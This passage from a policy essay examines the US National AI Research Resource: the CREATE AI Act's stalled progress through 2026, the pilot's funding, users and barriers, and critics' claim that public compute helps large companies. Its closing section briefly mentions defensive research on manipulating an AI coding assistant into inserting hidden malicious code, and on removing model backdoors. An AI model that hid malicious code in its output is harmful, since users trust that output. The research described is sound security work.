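The 2023 bill failed despite broad support. According to the 2024 coalition letter, the Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, the House Science Committee followed on 11 September, and 67 House members had cosponsored it. It went no further, and BillTrack50's *US HR5077* (2023) lists the House bill as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended. CRA concluded that the new version would need to pass as part of a larger legislative package.

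A possible package appeared in June 2026 as a draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which Kelley (2026) reported on in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One section would establish the NAIRR in law, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Others would create federal prizes for "grand challenges" in AI and a testbed programme that works with the NAIRR. Carson had called for testbeds in 2022 and grand challenges in 2023, so the draft matches his whole programme more closely than the CREATE AI Act does. Both are common ideas in science policy, so the overlap doesn't mean he influenced the draft.

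The draft would also tie the NAIRR to a much more divisive proposal, a three-year override of state laws on AI model development. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that by July the draft's rules for developers of the most advanced models had become a separate bill. The NAIRR section may therefore have to pass without the rest of the package.

The House Science Committee approved the substitute version of the CREATE AI Act by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. Members first adopted an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to ensure that the NAIRR's resources are interoperable. This matters in a federated system because researchers gain little from a network of sites if they have to rebuild their work each time they move between them. The unanimous vote suggests that the idea has few opponents on the committee, but it is weaker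 evidence that members are willing to fund it, since the text commits no money.

Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped that the House would take up this bill and nine other AI bills before the Congress ended, according to her office. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) listed the committee vote as the last action, and PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act* listed the Senate bill only as introduced. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the act by early December, alone or as part of a larger bill.

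MeriTalk reports that both chambers must pass a bill and the president must approve it by the end of December. The House and Senate would first have to agree on a single text, including whether the NAIRR should depend on NSF's assessment of the pilot. If no bill becomes law, both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce the act for a third time.

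## Would public compute spread the ability to shape AI?

The pilot has run for almost three years, long enough to test parts of Carson's argument. Shared compute can give more people a say over AI only if researchers outside the big companies are short of it and the programme supplies enough to people who didn't already have it. Even if both conditions are met, access to compute might not give these researchers influence over AI.

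### What holds researchers back

Some of the pilot's users clearly lacked compute. Sourwine reported on one group that was training a language model to help diagnose epilepsy. Using the pilot's machines cut the training time from a few weeks to a few days, which helped the group finish a paper. Hongbo Zhang of Middle Tennessee State University was developing humanoid robots for farm work, with custom datasets built from about 12,000 videos, and needed more computing power than the campus had. Zhang's case is much closer to the situation Carson describes, because Zhang probably couldn't have done the project at that size without outside machines, while the epilepsy group saved time on work it could already do.

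Broader evidence suggests that researchers need money and data as well as chips. In a Coalition for Independent Technology Research survey on the state of the field, 85 per cent of the researchers who responded called lack of funding a top barrier, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025). Funding pays for salaries, datasets and compute, so we can't tell from this figure how many of them would have spent extra money on computing.

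Early in the pilot, NSF asked researchers about their difficulties. Katie Antypas, who directs its advanced computing office, summarised the answers in a talk, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025). Her slide lists four barriers, all concerning data: some fields have too few large datasets, cleaning data takes a lot of work, privacy rules restrict sensitive collections, and large files are hard to store and move. The next slide presented NSF's spending on data, so Antypas may have picked the answers that led into it.

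The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had reached a similar view before the pilot existed. Its *RFI Response* (2021), a submission to the Task Force, examined the needs of four typical users: an undergraduate, an ordinary university researcher, a researcher with exceptional computing needs and an entrepreneur. CSET concluded that all four lacked usable data, and that the undergraduate and the entrepreneur depended on whatever free computing companies offered. Its first priority for the NAIRR was to serve start-ups, and its second was to hire people to prepare government datasets. It left academics off its list of priorities because those with grants could buy their own compute.

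That last judgement is out of date. CSET thought that matching the private sector's largest models would cost "as much as several million dollars", which a research agency could easily afford, but the cost has since risen far beyond that. CSET's point about data still holds, and so does its concern for start-ups, many of which would not qualify under the current bills.

People also need help using the resources they are given. OpenMined is a nonprofit that contributes privacy software to the pilot. Its *Two Years In* reports that, in the first year, listing resources on a portal was not enough and researchers needed training and continuing support. OpenMined has an interest in promoting its own tools, but NSF drew much the same lesson about coordination and training.

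Compute therefore constrains some researchers, but there is little evidence that it is the main constraint for most. This weakens the case for the NAIRR as mainly a way to buy chips more than it weakens Carson's case, because his account of the Florida project gave data and teaching as much weight as the computer.

### What the money would buy

The $2.6 billion Carson asked for comes to about $433 million a year over six years. The pilot is much smaller. It is unclear whether the $30 million from NSF in UIDP's *NAIRR and Beyond* (2025) is a yearly figure, like industry's $80 million in gifts. If so, the pilot is worth about $110 million a year.

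| | Total | Per year | Share of the yearly request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task Force plan** | $2.6 billion over six years | $433 million | 100% |
| **Pilot, cash and gifts** | Not fixed | Up to $110 million | About 25% |
| **Operations centre** | $35 million over five years | $7 million | Under 2% |

NSF's call for proposals offered a single award of up to $35 million over up to five years for the operations centre. Tech Brew reported that the centre would cost $35 million a year, which would make it five times as large over the full five years. The money pays for organisation and services, not a new supercomputer. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the centre will also train users, run a forum for their feedback, and look for whatever stops people from using the resource fully. That work could eventually produce better evidence on what holds them back.

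If an hour on one advanced chip costs $2, the pilot's whole $110 million would buy 55 million hours of chip time, enough to run about 6,300 chips day and night for a year. Split evenly among the 350 projects the pilot had approved as of April 2025, that would be about 18 chips each. The Task Force's plan set aside $375 million a year for the resources themselves, which at the same price would keep about 21,000 chips running.

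These numbers overstate the pilot's computing because they include software, datasets and staff time, but they also leave out the public supercomputers it uses, which NSF and the Department of Energy pay for from other budgets. NSF is adding to those machines with a new Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas. Antypas put the facility's total funding at about $457 million, slightly more than a full year of the Task Force's plan, and Bruch quotes its head as saying that it will supply computing that NAIRR users need.

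Eighteen chips for a year is a lot for most university groups. It is enough to adapt an existing model to a new task, train a small specialised one or run thousands of tests. For example, a group at the AI Institute for Resilient Agriculture used the pilot to train a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases, with a dataset of more than 134 million images paired with text.

The NAIRR would not give researchers enough computing power to compete with the companies that make the largest models. A firm that spends $100 billion a year on data centres would go through the Task Force's whole yearly budget in about a day and a half. Tech Brew quotes a Stanford policy brief from late 2024 as saying that no university in the world could build a frontier system "on par with industry". Even full funding for the NAIRR would not change that. In its lessons from the first year, NSF suggests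 that researchers may have to form consortia for the largest projects. The NAIRR can help people study and adapt powerful models, but companies will still decide which ones to build.

Budget documents for fiscal year 2026 don't show a large increase for the NAIRR either. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) reports that a Senate committee's bill included $30 million for the pilot, the same amount UIDP says NSF had already invested. In the AI chapter of its budget request, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, NSF promised to continue the pilot but gave no amount for it.

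NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is less encouraging. The agency plans to move the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but it requested $655 million for all its AI work, 32 per cent less than the $965 million in its 2025 plan. Congress may appropriate more. The growth in 2026 has come through related programmes, including the $100 million for regional hubs and $83 million that NSF awarded for data systems. Both should help NAIRR users, but neither is mainly for buying chips.

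### Who has used the pilot

The number of users has grown quickly. NSF had made just over 150 awards by October 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, in all 50 states, Washington and Puerto Rico. By September 2026 there were over 800 projects, according to NSF's announcement of the operations centre, and about 900 "research teams and educators", according to Bruch's article. These last two figures use different units, so they don't necessarily conflict.

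Reaching all 50 states was an advance on the 42 that Antypas counted in April 2025, but it shows little about how evenly the awards are spread. Six hundred teams could cover every state, Washington and Puerto Rico even if 549 of them were in California and each of the other 51 places had only one. Nobody suggests that the distribution is that uneven. To support his argument, Carson needs a count of awards and computing hours for each state and type of institution, preferably compared with the number of researchers in each.

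In the examples NSF chose for its 2024 article on the pilot, the smaller universities mostly received teaching tools. Southern Oregon University, which has few computing resources and many students who are the first in their families to attend college, used a cloud system at Indiana University to teach basic machine learning. The University of Southern Mississippi used an online platform for undergraduate work on cybersecurity. The same article describes an award of 5,000 supercomputer hours to David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. But Zhang's robotics work and a later security project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette are both research at less famous universities. Neither of NSF's two articles features a community college, the kind of institution that SeedAI has worked with most.

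Many users also had funding before they came to the pilot. According to Antypas, it came from 11 federal agencies, as well as from foundations and nonprofits. Prior funding is a sensible way to pick serious projects, but it also suggests that the pilot often adds compute to work that has already won a grant. Carson's case is partly about able people whom the grant system has missed.

The pilot seems to have been moderately selective. By April 2025 it had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way, a little under 60 per cent of the requests. Some requests were probably still waiting for a decision, so this isn't a final success rate.

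It is harder to tell how much of this research would have happened anyway. NSF's supercomputers served scientists long before the pilot, and when a pilot project gets time on one of them, some other project may get less. The companies' gifts more clearly add to what researchers can use. NSF says that for many teams the access enabled work that "would otherwise have been difficult or impossible", but a programme like this achieves much more if the work would have been impossible without it than if it would only have been difficult.

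NSF planned to study the pilot during the 2026 fiscal year if it had the resources. Under NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025), the agency would examine either the pilot's lessons for a full NAIRR or its early results, and would cover only one topic: trustworthy AI, health, or environment and infrastructure. Its staff might use interviews, documents and descriptive statistics. This kind of study can improve the programme's design, but it can't show what users would have achieved without the pilot. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed out would give a better idea of that. NSF would also be doing the evaluation itself, and the House substitute likewise calls for NSF to judge success.

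### The case that public compute helps big companies

In October 2021, while the Task Force was still collecting opinions, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology asked it to reconsider the whole project. Their comment, AI Now Institute and Data & Society's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), agrees with Carson that a few companies control the resources for AI but reaches the opposite conclusion.

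The institutes argued that no public body could build enough computing for large-scale AI research in the short or medium term. They quoted John Etchemendy, one of the resource's first advocates, who had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer centre would be a "huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. They concluded that the government would have to license computing from the same companies whose power the NAIRR was meant to offset, which would send public money to those companies. Researchers would also use the companies' tools, which influence what people research and how. The institutes expected all this to make the companies harder to regulate.

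They also thought the proposal defined AI research too narrowly, since lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had done much of the work on AI's harms without needing large computers. They worried about privacy if the NAIRR opened up government data, and wanted a pause until someone had solved that problem. They saw talk of a race with China as a story that suits large companies, because it makes regulation look unpatriotic.

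The institutes wanted the money for shared infrastructure to go instead to scholarships for underrepresented students, research on AI's social effects, fellowships placing scholars of those effects in federal agencies, and public forums where the communities most harmed by AI could help decide how it is designed and used. They also wanted NSF to stop running AI research institutes that it funds jointly with companies. They would spend directly on democratizing AI governance, while Carson expects democratizing AI development to lead to democratized governance.

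Carson described this dispute in his October 2022 talk, shortly after the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people from automated systems. He said some people thought the blueprint and the NAIRR were incompatible, because a large company would inevitably capture the resource or because the resource would support the wrong kinds of research. He didn't name the critics, but both complaints appear in the institutes' comment.

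He answered that principles aren't enough. He agreed that AI should be safe and trustworthy and that people should have some recourse when it harms them, though he doubted that a human needs to rule on every case. He thought existing law could deal with obvious discrimination. For harms that depend on context, he argued, people need a place to test the systems, and a wide range of people need to take part. This answers the complaint about the wrong research well, because a testbed that included nonprofits and community colleges could study the harms that worried the institutes. But it wouldn't help a historian or a tenants' group with no use for computing power.

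The testbed design addresses the complaint about capture less well. With many regional sites, there would be no one giant contract, so no single supplier could own the system. But the institutes worried about dependence on the whole industry, and ten sites that rent from three cloud companies would still depend on those companies. Carson is also less worried about corporate money than the institutes were. In the same talk, he said he would welcome a company that brought a good plan worth $100 million, provided it was collaborative and didn't try to seize control.

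The pilot provides some evidence for each side. The institutes said the NAIRR would deepen dependence on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM, and all four contribute to the pilot. By UIDP's figures, industry supplies almost three-quarters of the pilot's yearly value. According to Antypas's slides, the largest computing awards were made with industry and the Department of Energy, so some of the most demanding projects depend on donors. Students who learn on one company's cloud may also keep using it, which gives the company a commercial reason to contribute.

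So far, however, technology companies have mostly given services away rather than received the large public payment the institutes predicted. A funded NAIRR could reverse this if it spent its budget on commercial clouds. The claim that public computing could not be a serious alternative also looks too strong. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects were using resources supported by federal agencies and 172 were using industry's, with some using both. Public machines still depend on the chipmakers, but donors cannot withdraw them as they could donated services.

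Public money brings dependence on the government. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need safeguards against government as well as corporate influence. In April 2025, NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. Kelley reported that some of the cancelled work dealt with detecting deepfakes, which NSF had listed among the pilot's research topics only a few months earlier. The cancelled grants may not have involved the pilot, but an agency that can end a grant for political reasons could do the same with computing time.

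### Safety research on the pilot

People with access to public compute can most clearly influence AI through research that exposes faults in systems other people rely on. The Louisiana group built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output looked normal, and found a new kind of security risk. Of the projects NSF has highlighted, this is the closest to the adversarial fine-tuning that Carson wanted the NAIRR to host. A University of Washington group studied how to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In its project descriptions, NSF doesn't mention any company changing a product because of this work.

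The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project at Northeastern University, resembles Carson's idea of a shared place to study powerful models. Antypas described it as a system that lets scientists examine and alter the internals of models with trillions of parameters, or adjustable numbers. NSF says researchers will use it with the DeltaAI supercomputer to see how language models process information.

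Other parts of Carson's safety proposal do not appear in NSF's accounts of the pilot: a confidential exchange between companies and government, a shared collection of audit findings, and a protected site for model weights that are too dangerous to publish. The pilot does have a secure section, but NSF attributes the demand for it to people with sensitive data. All three missing parts would require companies to share something they normally keep private, and a programme that relies on those companies for most of its value is in a weak position to demand it.
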